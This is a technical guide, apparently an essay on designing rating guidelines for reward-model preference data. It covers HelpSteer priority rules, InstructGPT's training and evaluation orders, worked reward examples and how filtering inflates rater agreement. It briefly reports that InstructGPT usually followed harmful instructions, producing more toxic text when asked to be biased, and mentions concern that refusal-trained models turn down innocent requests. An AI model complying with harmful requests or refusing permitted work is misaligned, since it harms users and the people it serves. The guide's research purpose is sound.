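| Better (2) | Both responses are correct, but one is clearer or better formatted | The better response is misleading or misses some instructions, and the worse one is wrong or follows none |
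| Much better (3) | Major differences in readability and formatting | One response is correct and the other isn't, or one follows all instructions and the other doesn't follow them |

Preferring a correct answer to an incorrect one gets a strength rating of 3, and so does preferring a neatly formatted answer to an equally correct but messy one. Preferring a misleading answer to a wrong one gets only a 2. The scaled loss multiplies each pair's loss by its strength, so the formatting preference gets as much weight as the first preference and more than the last.

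Suppose a reward model gives *a* points for a correct answer and *b* points for a good layout, and both start at 0. One training step of size 1 on a "much better" pair (strength 3) that differs only in correctness raises *a* by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the same step on a "much better" pair that differs only in layout raises *b* by 1.5. The model then gives the same score to a correct answer with a poor layout and a wrong answer with a good one. If the layout pair had a strength of 1, *b* would rise by only 0.5, and the model would give the correct answer a 73% chance of being preferred.

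NVIDIA made only one pass over the data when training its Bradley-Terry models, because further passes led to overfitting, so the size of each training step matters. With unlimited training, the two scores would depend more on how consistently raters chose each quality than on the weights.

Layout was probably a minor influence overall. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the written justifications, and 61.4% discussed correctness or completeness, while 13.5% discussed how well structured a response was. These figures aren't broken down by strength of preference, so it is unclear how often raters gave a 3 for presentation alone.

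The published examples don't resolve the problem. In the "much better" example, the user asks for four ways to increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters. The losing response uses capitals and gets facts about respiration wrong, so both faults count against it. The "better" example compares two short, accurate paragraphs on renewable energy. Its justification is that one "could consider" the first paragraph better for its additional information, which sounds more like a slight preference.

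The simplest fix is to cap preferences based only on presentation at "slightly better". If the layout is so bad that the user can't find or use the answer, the rater should treat the response as failing the request. "Much better" would then require one response to get the main answer right and the other to get it wrong. But raters could no longer use preference strength to record large differences in layout, so a team that needs this information can ask for a separate formatting score.

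### NVIDIA's rules for code and other languages

Unlike *HelpSteer2-Preference*, *HelpSteer3-Preference* includes code and prompts in languages other than English, so Wang and colleagues added rules for them. Raters had to check whether code had enough comments to be readable and followed an established coding style. Comments aren't in the published priority order, but they fit best under clarity, which ranks below correctness, so working code without comments should beat well-commented code that fails. Stating this in the instructions would be safer, because some programmers treat comments as a requirement.

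The added rules may have changed what raters paid attention to. Raters used words about length in 38.0% of justifications for code and 31.3% for general prompts, and words about complexity in 12.5% and 8.6%. Wang and colleagues think the rules on comments and style are the likely reason. The code responses were also longer on average, which could explain some of the difference.

When a response to a multilingual prompt was in the wrong language, raters took points off according to how much trouble this would cause the user. NVIDIA told them to assume the user was fluent in English.

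| Language of the prompt | Language of the response | Points off (on a scale from 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | English | 2 |
| Chinese | Japanese | 4 |
| Two or more, with no language requested | Any of them | 0 |

The deduction applies to coherence and therefore also to helpfulness. An otherwise perfect answer in English drops from 5 to 3, which is still higher than the score for a Chinese answer that is only slightly helpful. An otherwise perfect answer in Japanese drops to 1, the same score as a useless answer in Chinese. Raters can apply this rule easily, although many Chinese speakers don't read English. Because NVIDIA wrote its assumption down, a team with different users can see it and change the deduction.

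NVIDIA also changed the order to put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, length, and complexity. It defines overall helpfulness as a score that takes all the other qualities into account. Raters therefore make most trade-offs when they choose that score, and they have no priority order for choosing it. The rest of the list matters mainly when two responses are equally helpful.

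Preference strength now depends on the difference in helpfulness scores: up to one point for "slightly better", one or two for "better", and at least two for "much better". But another rule still assigns "much better" to major differences in formatting. If two accurate answers get a 5 and a 4 because one is badly laid out, the one-point difference rules out "much better", but the formatting rule requires it.

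The revision fixed one of the contradictions in the HelpSteer2 guidelines. Raters now tick the false-premise box only when a response fails to address a false premise it should have addressed, so a response that corrects the user no longer gets a tick. But the revision also introduced a contradiction. Under one passage, raters can break ties in favor of either the longer or the shorter response, while under another, they should prefer the shorter one.

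### OpenAI's two priority orders for InstructGPT

OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

The researchers put helpfulness first in training because putting harmlessness first would have required decisions they weren't ready to make. The model would have had to refuse some requests, and the right amount of refusal depends on the application. For example, toxic text is harmful in a customer chat but useful for training a filter to detect it. The researchers also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests.

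InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions. When instructed to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. One would expect this from the priority order used for the training labels, but OpenAI did not train a second model on labels made under the other order, so the order's effect is unknown.

Changing the priority order between training and evaluation also makes the results harder to interpret. If evaluators mark an answer down for helping with something harmful, training may have failed, or the model may have learned what the training labels rewarded. A team could better tell which happened by having raters judge a sample of the same answers under both orders.

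The evaluation instructions included an exception. Raters should prefer the more helpful output if it met three conditions:

- It is much more helpful than the other output.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medical advice, legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

If two outputs were about equally helpful but had different faults, raters had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell which that was. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested asking which output the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant.

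### A warm answer with a wrong date

Suppose a user is writing a speech for her grandmother's funeral and asks for the date of the first Moon landing, which her grandmother loved to describe watching. The warm response is "I'm so sorry for your loss. What a lovely memory to share. The landing was on 19 July 1969." The curt response gives the correct date, "20 July 1969", and nothing else.

Under NVIDIA's guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a curt but correct response is "much better" than a warm but incorrect one. None of the four criteria covers warmth. OpenAI's evaluation instructions treat kindness as part of harmlessness, which ranks joint first with truthfulness, so a rater has to decide which fault would harm the user more. For example, a wrong date read out at a funeral is probably worse than a brusque reply, but some raters might mark a tie.

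Real raters also disagree about such cases. In *ProSocialAlign* (2025), annotators chose between responses to 100 sensitive queries. Their votes split evenly on some, often because they had to weigh empathy against truthfulness or sensitivity against helpfulness without an explicit rule.

Now suppose that two teams label the funeral example under opposite orders.

| Priority order | Chosen response | Rejected response |
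|---|---|---|
| Truth before warmth | Curt, with the correct date | Warm, with the wrong date |
| Warmth before truth | Warm, with the wrong date | Curt, with the correct date |

Each pair can also teach the reward model something the team didn't intend. Suppose it gives *t* points for the correct date and *w* points for warmth, both starting at 0. With the plain Bradley-Terry loss and one gradient step of size 1, the truth-first pair moves *t* to 0.5 and *w* to −0.5. The model has learned to penalise warmth as much as it rewards the correct date, although the team has nothing against warmth. If the priority order put warmth first, the model would learn to penalise the correct date.

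Both teams can correct this by adding two pairs on which their priority orders agree. A warm, correct response should beat both a curt, correct one and a warm one with the wrong date. After one step on each of these pairs, the truth-first model has *t* = 0.88 and *w* = 0.12, and the warmth-first model has *t* = 0.12 and *w* = 0.88.

| Response | Score with truth first | Score with warmth first |
|---|---|---|
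| Warm and correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Curt and correct | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Warm with the wrong date | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Curt with the wrong date | 0 | 0 |

Both models now prefer the response that is warm and correct. They differ only in which fault they tolerate, as their teams intended.

Weighting by strength makes these extra pairs more important. If the first truth-first pair has a strength of 3, *w* falls to −1.5. A pair that differs only in warmth would have a strength of 1 under the repaired definitions, and it would take three steps at that strength to make *w* positive again. A team that puts truth first should therefore collect plenty of pairs of correct responses that differ only in tone.

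### Strict orders, stated trade-offs and case-by-case judgement

Under a strict order, any difference on a higher criterion outweighs all differences on lower ones. Raters can apply such an order consistently, and a reviewer can easily check their choices. But it gives absurd results when the difference on the higher criterion is tiny. If instruction following always comes first and the user asked for 100 words, a 101-word response loses to a much worse one of exactly 100. NVIDIA softened its order by giving more weight to core instructions, which leaves raters to decide which instructions are core.

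A stated trade-off describes how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. OpenAI's three conditions do this in words, while *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used numbers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earned one cent per comparison, had to choose the answer that best fitted weights of 0.7071 for helpfulness and 0.7071 for appropriate length. Since the weights are equal, "treat both as equally important" would have been easier to follow, but even that wording doesn't define how much extra length cancels out a given gain in helpfulness.

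Numerical weights make more sense if raters have already scored each quality. The scoring guide in *Pragma-VL* (2026) has five pairs of weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, from (1.0, 0.0) for a completely harmless query to (0.0, 1.0) at the other extreme. If Response A scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and Response B scores 4 and 9, then A has the higher weighted score under the first pair (8 to 4) and B has the higher one under the last (9 to 3).

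| Type of query | Weights | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless | 0.7, 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Grey area or controversial | 0.5, 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

When the weights depend on the type of query, two raters who agree on every score can still choose different winners because they classify the query differently. The weights work only if the guide clearly defines each query type, ideally with borderline examples.

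With case-by-case judgement, raters weigh the criteria themselves. Raters for *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compare two responses for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, and then choose the one that is more helpful and satisfactory overall. This avoids the absurd results of a strict order and can reveal trade-offs that the team hadn't considered. But each rater may apply a different order, and the reward model then learns a mixture of these orders. The team can at least use the separate comparisons to work out afterwards which qualities tended to decide the overall choice.

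| Approach | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order | One quality really should win, as when only one response answers the question correctly | Trivial differences override important ones |
| Stated trade-off | The right choice depends on conditions that raters can recognise | Raters disagree about whether the conditions apply |
| Case-by-case judgement | The team wants the raters' own view, or the cases are too varied for a rule | Each rater sets her own priorities |

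None of these guidelines comes with an experiment comparing models trained under different priority rules, so the choice of rule rests mainly on reasoning. A mixture is probably best for general use, with a strict rule for errors in the main answer, a trade-off for smaller faults and the rater's own judgement for matters of taste.

### Writing a rule for a hard case

A good rule describes a situation that raters can recognise, tells them what to do and shows where the rule stops. One example is NVIDIA's rule for outdated answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Suppose the user asks how many times Spain has won football's European Championship, and the response gives the total from before Spain's win in July 2024. Raters take points off for correctness unless the response says how current its information is. They also don't penalise a response that declines to answer because its knowledge is too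 old, as long as it explains why.

Raters can't apply a rule that requires them to guess. OpenAI first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. It asked about specific faults instead, such as sexual or violent content or insults to a protected group.

A general principle with one example can replace many exceptions. NVIDIA told its raters to consider the overall impact of errors instead of counting them. In its example, the user asks who won Euro 2024. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. The first response is better despite having more errors, because it gets the winner right. The same principle covers wrong dates in biographies and misspelt names in recipes.

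Every exception can also conflict with other rules. Five rules form 10 pairs that might conflict, and 15 rules form 105. Before adding a rule, its writer should try to invent two responses that the new rule and an existing one would rank differently. If this is easy, the instructions need to state which rule takes priority. A case that is both rare and unimportant doesn't need a rule. Raters can decide it with a general question like OpenAI's about the customer assistant.

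Raters should see only the rules that apply to their work. NVIDIA's guidelines list 11 reasons to skip a task, but several apply only to certain groups of raters. Raters of code, for example, need nine of the 11. Giving each group its own version would spare raters from working out which reasons to ignore.

The following instructions, invented for illustration and untested, combine the repairs suggested above. Raters go through the steps in order and stop at the first one that separates the responses.

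| Step | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefer the response that correctly gives the user the main thing they asked for. Correcting a false premise counts, and so does explaining that a question has no definite answer. | Much better |
| 2 | Prefer the response whose other errors and missed instructions would cause the user less trouble. Consider their impact, not their number. | Better |
| 3 | Prefer the response with the more suitable tone, layout and wording. | Slightly better |
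| 4 | Prefer the shorter response. | Slightly better |

Step 1 settles the table with the wrong capital, the question about Einstein, the date of the Moon landing and the winner of Euro 2024. Two accurate answers that differ only in layout reach step 3, so formatting can't count as much as accuracy. But tying strength ratings to the steps makes them less precise, because a trivial missed instruction and a serious one both count as "better" at step 2.

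Some cases remain difficult, such as the earlier choice between a response that names all five Nordic capitals but gets a date wrong and an accurate response that leaves out one capital. Raters who think four capitals don't count as the main answer will stop at step 1 and choose the complete response. Others will go on to step 2 and may choose the accurate one. If such cases are common, the team should decide which response it wants and add the pair as an example.

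## Piloting the instructions and measuring agreement

No rater has used the four-step instructions above, so they may be less clear than they look. In a pilot, a small group of raters labels a sample using draft instructions so that the team can find faults before paying for thousands of labels. Several experiments show how much labels can change when only the task wording or screen layout changes.

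### Experiments with wording and layout

In *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, Hansen and Søgaard (2021) studied how words in guidelines end up in the data. In one of their datasets, a person plays a digital assistant and talks with a user about films. The assistants' guidelines had 324 words, of which 20 were forms of "like". The assistants used "like" in their first turn in 72% of conversations, and when they did, 58% of users repeated it in their first reply.

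A classifier trained to find statements of preference in these conversations came to rely on the word "like". Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections, was 79.1 on the original test sentences. The score fell by 5.3 points when the researchers replaced "like" with "am out of this world passionate about", and it was 13.2 points lower on sentences from Reddit than on the original ones. These figures don't measure the effect of changing the guidelines, because only the test sentences changed. The long phrase is also unusual, and replacing "like" with "love" lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Varying the verb in the training data recovered most of the loss on the long phrase but only 1.6 points on Reddit, so most of the Reddit drop probably had other causes.

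Hansen and Søgaard also ran a small experiment in which they asked online workers how they would answer a question about films, varying whether the question used "like", "love" or "prefer". They collected 40 replies per verb, and workers were clearly more likely to use the verb they had just read. Raters may echo their guidelines in the same way when they write justifications, so counting the words in those justifications could partly measure the vocabulary of the guidelines.

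The order of instructions can matter too. One ticket-booking dataset was collected using two sets of guidelines that listed the details of a booking in different orders. The film's title came up before the city in 75% of conversations when the guidelines listed it first, and in 57% when they didn't. But the theatre's name came after the city about nine times in ten under both sets, so the order may matter most where people have no strong habit of their own.

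Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, changed only the layout of the task. They randomly assigned 917 people in the US to one of five layouts and collected three labels per layout for each of 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labeled up to 50 tweets, judging whether each contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

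| Layout | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters who judged all their tweets for hate speech first found a quarter more hate speech than raters who saw that question and a second one on the same screen. This may be because raters who have ticked one box feel they have dealt with the tweet. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout, because it takes the fewest clicks.

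The layout also slightly affected models trained on the labels. On a test set with labels from all five layouts, the model trained on single-screen labels was the worst at detecting offensive language. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 0.772, and the others scored between 0.792 and 0.802.

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested ten versions of a question about how offensive a text is and ten versions of a question about emotions. Ten people judged each text under each version, and no rater saw more than one version of a question. The researchers then compared the answers to each variant with the answers to the original wording.

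| Change that altered the answers significantly | Change with no significant effect |
|---|---|
| Offensiveness: labels in reverse order | Offensiveness: "and" instead of "or" in the list of labels |
| Offensiveness: new names for the labels | Offensiveness: labels with typing errors |
| Offensiveness: a scale from 1 to 7 instead of five labels | Offensiveness: labels in capitals |
| Offensiveness: definitions of the task and the labels | Offensiveness: a request to be careful |
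| Offensiveness: a request for a confidence score | Emotion: a request for a confidence score |
| Emotion: alternative labels | Emotion: labels in a different order |
| Emotion: labels with typing errors | Emotion: a definition of the task |
| Emotion: a request to be careful | Emotion: a request for an explanation |

In the emotion question, replacing "or" with "and" also had no significant effect, nor did using capitals. Eight of the 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. But only changing the labels had an effect in both tasks, and part of the effect of a seven-point scale may be mechanical. So a team can correct a conjunction without much worry, but should pilot again after renaming the points on a scale. Asking for an explanation increased the time raters needed from 7–8 minutes to about 16, without significantly changing their answers.

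These experiments show that labels change, but not whether they improve. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) could test for improvement because each of its 252 deliberately ambiguous sentences had a reference label that its writer and at least two other native speakers had accepted. Two groups of 53 people labelled the sentences as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. One group had a short task description with two examples, and the other had a definition of sentiment, three examples of each label and rules for nine kinds of difficult sentence.

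| | Detailed instructions | Minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Individual labels that matched the standard | 70% | 67% |
| Majority labels that matched the standard | 86% | 79% |
| Same label from the same rater a week later | 77% | 80% |
| Median time for the first session | 62 minutes | 41 minutes |

The detailed instructions lowered agreement but brought the majority label closer to the standard. The difference was greatest for sentences with two opposing sentiments. Under the detailed rules, "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude" is mixed, but changing "rude" to "very rude" makes it negative, because the stronger sentiment determines the label. This rule required raters to judge how strong each sentiment was, and their judgements differed. Without it, many raters probably called all such sentences mixed and so agreed with each other.

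In Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, by contrast, detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. Those raters made a yes-or-no decision, while the raters in this study had four labels and nine special cases to remember. Äyräväinen and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions work only if raters engage with them and if the rules fit the way people would approach the task anyway. The standard followed the detailed rules, so comparing the groups against it favours the detailed group. With 53 votes per sentence, individual errors also largely cancel out. A team with three votes per item should probably expect less than the seven-point improvement in majority labels.

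None of these experiments used pairs of long chatbot responses, so a team can't predict from them how its own draft will perform.

### Running a pilot

The following procedure combines steps that different teams have used. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. Build a gold set. Several members of the team label the same items separately under the draft and then settle their differences.
2. Train raters and give them a qualifying test on part of the gold set.
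3. Write two versions of the doubtful passages and assign each rater to one version at random. Both groups label the same items.
4. Calculate agreement separately for each axis, before removing any ratings. Compare the labels with the rest of the gold set.
5. Discuss the disputed items with the raters, and ask which sentence in the instructions each of them relied on.
6. Revise the instructions.
7. Repeat the test with new raters and new items.

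When the people who wrote the rules try applying them first, they often find faults before any rater sees the draft. If they can't agree on how to apply the rules, raters won't either. The gold set needs items for every important rule, including cases just outside that rule's scope, and should cover only questions with a prescribed answer. For matters of taste, the team can use attention checks and repeated items instead.

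*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang et al.) reports that, for the original HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA gave raters a training course and preliminary assignments and admitted only those who passed. However, short tests are unreliable. To pass the 25-item test for *AlpacaFarm*, a candidate had to match the researchers on at least 18 items. A candidate who matches them 75% of the time in the long run would have a 27% chance of failing, and one who matches them 65% of the time would have a 31% chance of passing. With 100 items and the same threshold, these risks fall to about 15% and 12%.

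A pilot also shows how strict the attention checks should be. Äyräväinen and colleagues planned to accept participants who passed three of six checks, but their pilot suggested that many weren't paying attention, so they raised the threshold to five. Requiring all six would have excluded about half the participants.

Each rater should see only one version of the instructions, because raters can't forget the first version when they use the second. The groups can be small if the team has enough items. Äyräväinen and colleagues used data from five pilot raters per version to simulate larger studies, and found that with 252 sentences, ten raters per version would detect a difference in alpha of 0.14 about 99% of the time. Detecting smaller differences takes more raters, as does comparing versions on the few items that fall under one rule.

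The version of the instructions with the highest agreement isn't always the best one. Suppose a team tests three versions of the rule about uncertainty on two kinds of pair: those where the question has a definite answer, like the one about the cannonball and the pumpkin, and those where it doesn't, like the one about the next World Cup. Each pair contains a direct response and a hedged one. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that raters split the same way on every pair of a given kind.

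| Wording | Hedged response chosen, open questions | Hedged response chosen, settled questions | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reward humility." | 85% | 55% | 63% |
| "Always prefer the more cautious response." | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| "Prefer the response that expresses uncertainty only if the question has no definite answer." | 90% | 10% | 82% |

The second version has the highest agreement, but it makes raters choose the wrong response to nearly every settled question. The team would have missed this if it had piloted the rule only on open questions. The team wants the third version, and the remaining disagreement may come from raters who misjudge whether a question is settled.

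When the team discusses disputed items, it should keep the original labels, because raters who change their minds in a meeting may only be deferring to a confident colleague. The team needs to learn why each rater chose their label. If two raters quote different sentences from the instructions to support opposite choices, the instructions contain a conflict. If neither can find a relevant sentence, a rule is missing or the question is a matter of taste.

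The last step needs new raters because those who took part in the discussion know the answers even if the revised text is no clearer. A clarification given only by email or in a call may help the current raters, but it won't reach raters who join later or readers of the published guidelines. The gold set also needs new items, since the writers will have fitted the revision to the old ones.

The pilot should use the same screens and question order that raters will see later, and it should last about as long as a normal session. Li and colleagues warn that some of their participants may have stopped reading the instructions once they knew the task. A pilot with ten items per rater would not reveal that, but comparing accuracy on early and late gold items in a full-length pilot would.

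### Why agreement rose in HelpSteer2

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues give quadratic weighted kappa at three stages of the project.

| Axis | Initial collection | After improvements | First rise | After final filtering | Second rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.241 | 0.791 | 0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.243 | 0.793 | 0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.428 | 0.041 |
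| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.123 | 0.427 | 0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.194 | 0.548 | 0.012 |

NVIDIA and its vendor made several changes at once that could have contributed to the first rise. They clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. They removed ratings from people whom the vendor no longer trusted or who consistently disagreed with others. They collected up to five ratings per sample and kept the three that agreed most. At least two people also reviewed every annotation. The published figures don't show how much the clearer guidelines contributed.

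The second rise came only from filtering. The team dropped samples on which the helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. Kappa rose most for helpfulness and correctness, which are closely correlated, and hardly at all for complexity and verbosity. Overall, NVIDIA and its vendor excluded about half of the annotations.

Keeping only the closest ratings raises agreement even if raters understand the instructions no better. Suppose five raters score a response 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4 for helpfulness. The average squared difference between two raters is 5.4. Keeping the three closest scores, 3, 3 and 4, reduces it to 0.67, but it also removes the two raters who thought the response was poor and raises the average score from 2.2 to 3.3. If those two had looked up a false claim that the others missed, the filter has removed the correct ratings.

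Even random scores look reliable after this treatment. If five raters each choose a score from 0 to 4 at random, their expected kappa is 0. Keeping the closest three scores from each of the 3,125 possible sets of five gives an average squared difference of 0.63 between two retained scores in a set, while pairing the retained scores by chance would give about 3.5. Kappa is then 1 − 0.63/3.5, or about 0.82. Adding a rule against gaps of more than two points would not change this, because the closest three of five scores on this scale never differ by more than two.

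NVIDIA's raters weren't choosing at random, so the effect on its figures was probably smaller. NVIDIA added a fourth and fifth rater only when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Samples had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth of them would have had five.

The preference labels show how much filtering can raise agreement in real ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw votes. Keeping the three closest votes and dropping widely split tasks raised it to 0.843, and removing pairs whose average rounded to 0 raised it to 0.878. The instructions did not change, but the first step alone raised kappa by 0.354, more than the whole rise for helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* (0.326). Filtering could therefore explain most of that rise, although clarified rules may well have helped too.

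Filtering can still be useful. Noisy labels can mislead a reward model, and Wang and colleagues trained strong reward models on a small, heavily filtered dataset. But kappa calculated after filtering measures agreement only on the labels that remain, so a team that wants to know whether raters understood its instructions needs kappa from before filtering. Filtering also removes difficult items along with careless ratings. Äyräväinen and colleagues warn that a system tested only on items that people agree about will look more accurate than it is.

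NVIDIA could have measured the effect of a clarification by giving a sample of the same responses to two new groups of raters, one with the old guidelines and one with the new, and comparing the two groups' unfiltered agreement. The project had about 1,000 raters, so such a test would have been a small addition.

### When kappa is low although raters mostly agree

Kappa compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce. If nearly all responses deserve the same score, chance produces little disagreement, and even a few one-point differences can push kappa to 0 or below. Here two raters score ten responses for coherence:

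| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The raters match on 6 of the 10 responses and differ by one point on the other 4, so the observed mean squared difference is 0.4. Both raters have a variance of 0.16 and the same mean, so the difference expected by chance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/0.32 = −0.25.

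The two raters in the earlier worked example also had six exact matches and four one-point differences, but their kappa was 0.89 because the responses they rated covered a wider range, with scores from 0 to 4. The negative kappa is still informative, since it correctly reflects that the raters here never picked out the same response as less coherent. A reward model would therefore learn nothing reliable about coherence from their scores.

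Coherence in *HelpSteer2* had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. The final kappas were 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.428 for coherence, but if the standard deviations describe averages of three ratings, both kappas imply a mean squared difference of roughly 0.8 between two raters. Rewriting the coherence scale might therefore raise its kappa less than adding some incoherent responses to the sample.

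Yes-or-no judgements can produce even stranger results. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two people checked the materials for a test of whether chatbots use remembered preferences at the right times.

| Question | Judgements | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the preference guide the answer in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | Undefined |
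| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Do the two situations in a pair differ only as intended? | 200 | 99.50% | 0.000 |

For the third question, one annotator rejected three of the 400 requests and the other rejected six different ones, so they agreed on 391 (97.75%). Two people accepting requests at random at the same rates would agree on 97.77%, slightly more than the annotators did. In the second row, both annotators accepted everything, so chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

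The percentage and the kappa are both accurate. The percentage shows that both annotators found nearly all the requests acceptable, but the kappa gives no evidence that they can recognise the same bad ones. As Lu and colleagues point out, agreement on the dominant category doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions. This is harmless if the team only wants to confirm that its material is mostly sound, but it would be serious for a safety check, which is meant to find the rare "fail".

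A team should report the distribution of scores and the percentage of matching scores alongside kappa. If one answer dominates, it should also count how often both raters chose the rare one. A pilot can reduce this imbalance by including more poor responses, perhaps a third of the sample, so that raters have more chances to disagree. Agreement on such a sample will differ from agreement on ordinary data, so the team shouldn't compare the two.

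### Finding out why raters disagree

Ruling out a narrow range as the reason for a low kappa doesn't show why raters disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs on which raters had favoured different responses. Such pairs made up 24% of HelpSteer2, counting samples that NVIDIA had left out of the published version, and 39% of MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair. After developing a list of causes on 100 pairs from each dataset, three of the researchers classified another 50 from each. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100%.

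| Source of disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 44% | 38% |
| Format | 32% | 20% |
| Aesthetic taste, as with poems | 22% | 14% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 22% | 20% |
| Errors in a response | 24% | 14% |

The remaining four categories concern refusals, which caused few disagreements in HelpSteer2 but more in MultiPref. For example, raters disagreed about which of two refusals was better in 20% of the MultiPref pairs. The percentages are approximate because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement (kappa just under 0.6).

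The list has no category for unclear rating instructions, although they cause disagreement, as they did for coherence in HelpSteer2. A researcher who looks only at the prompt, the responses and the scores can't easily detect this confusion and may classify it as taste. For piloting, sorting disagreements into four causes is more useful because each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Sign in the pilot | Remedy |
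|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Raters don't know whether coherence covers earlier turns | They cite different rules, or read one rule differently | Rewrite the rule and test it on new raters |
| Ambiguous prompt | The user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one response introduces itself while the other shows a command prompt | They describe the user's request differently | Say which reading counts, accept both, or skip the prompt |
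| Differing taste | A user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, and gets 356 words or 53 | They understand the rules and the request, and repeat their choices later | Keep every vote, or adopt a rule and acknowledge it as the team's choice |
| Error | A rater overlooks a false statement | She changes her score when she sees the evidence | Correct the label, and give raters more time or training |

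The same disagreement can belong in different rows depending on a team's instructions. If the instructions don't mention length, a preference for the 356-word answer is a matter of taste. If they tell raters to prefer the shorter of two equally good responses, the team has to ask the rater whether she misapplied the rule or thought the extra detail made the longer response better.

Liu and colleagues argue that checking raters against an expert works poorly for preferences, because a careful rater may legitimately disagree with the expert. They propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. This detects inattention well but not misunderstanding, since a rater who has misread a rule may misapply it the same way every time.

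Repeated items also show how much agreement is realistic. In the experiment by Äyräväinen and colleagues, people with detailed instructions gave the same label a week later to 88% of sentences with an explicit sentiment, but to only 63% of sentences that expressed a wish or request. When raters change their own labels that often, different raters are unlikely to agree much better, and more training in the same rules may not help. The team could instead split the category, rewrite the question or stop asking it.

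When raters' tastes really differ, averaging their votes makes a reward model overconfident. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference for one response when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every vote separately. A model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better at separating contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on AUROC, a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A team can train such a model only if it has kept the individual votes.

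### Comparing raters from different vendors

Two groups of raters can each have high internal agreement and still use a scale differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from Scale AI gave stronger preferences than those from Translated, the vendor for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters' training or easier multilingual prompts could explain this. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared before April 2023, when chatbots were weaker and people may have asked simpler questions.

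Comparing all the subsets, and the earlier dataset, shows that neither explanation is enough by itself.

| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Labels cluster near | Standard deviation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 | 2.04 | 0.896 |
| Science and technology | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 | 2.06 | 0.894 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | −2 and 2 | 1.92 | 0.897 |
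| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.70 | 0.857 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | Mostly ShareGPT | 0 | 1.72 | 0.878 |

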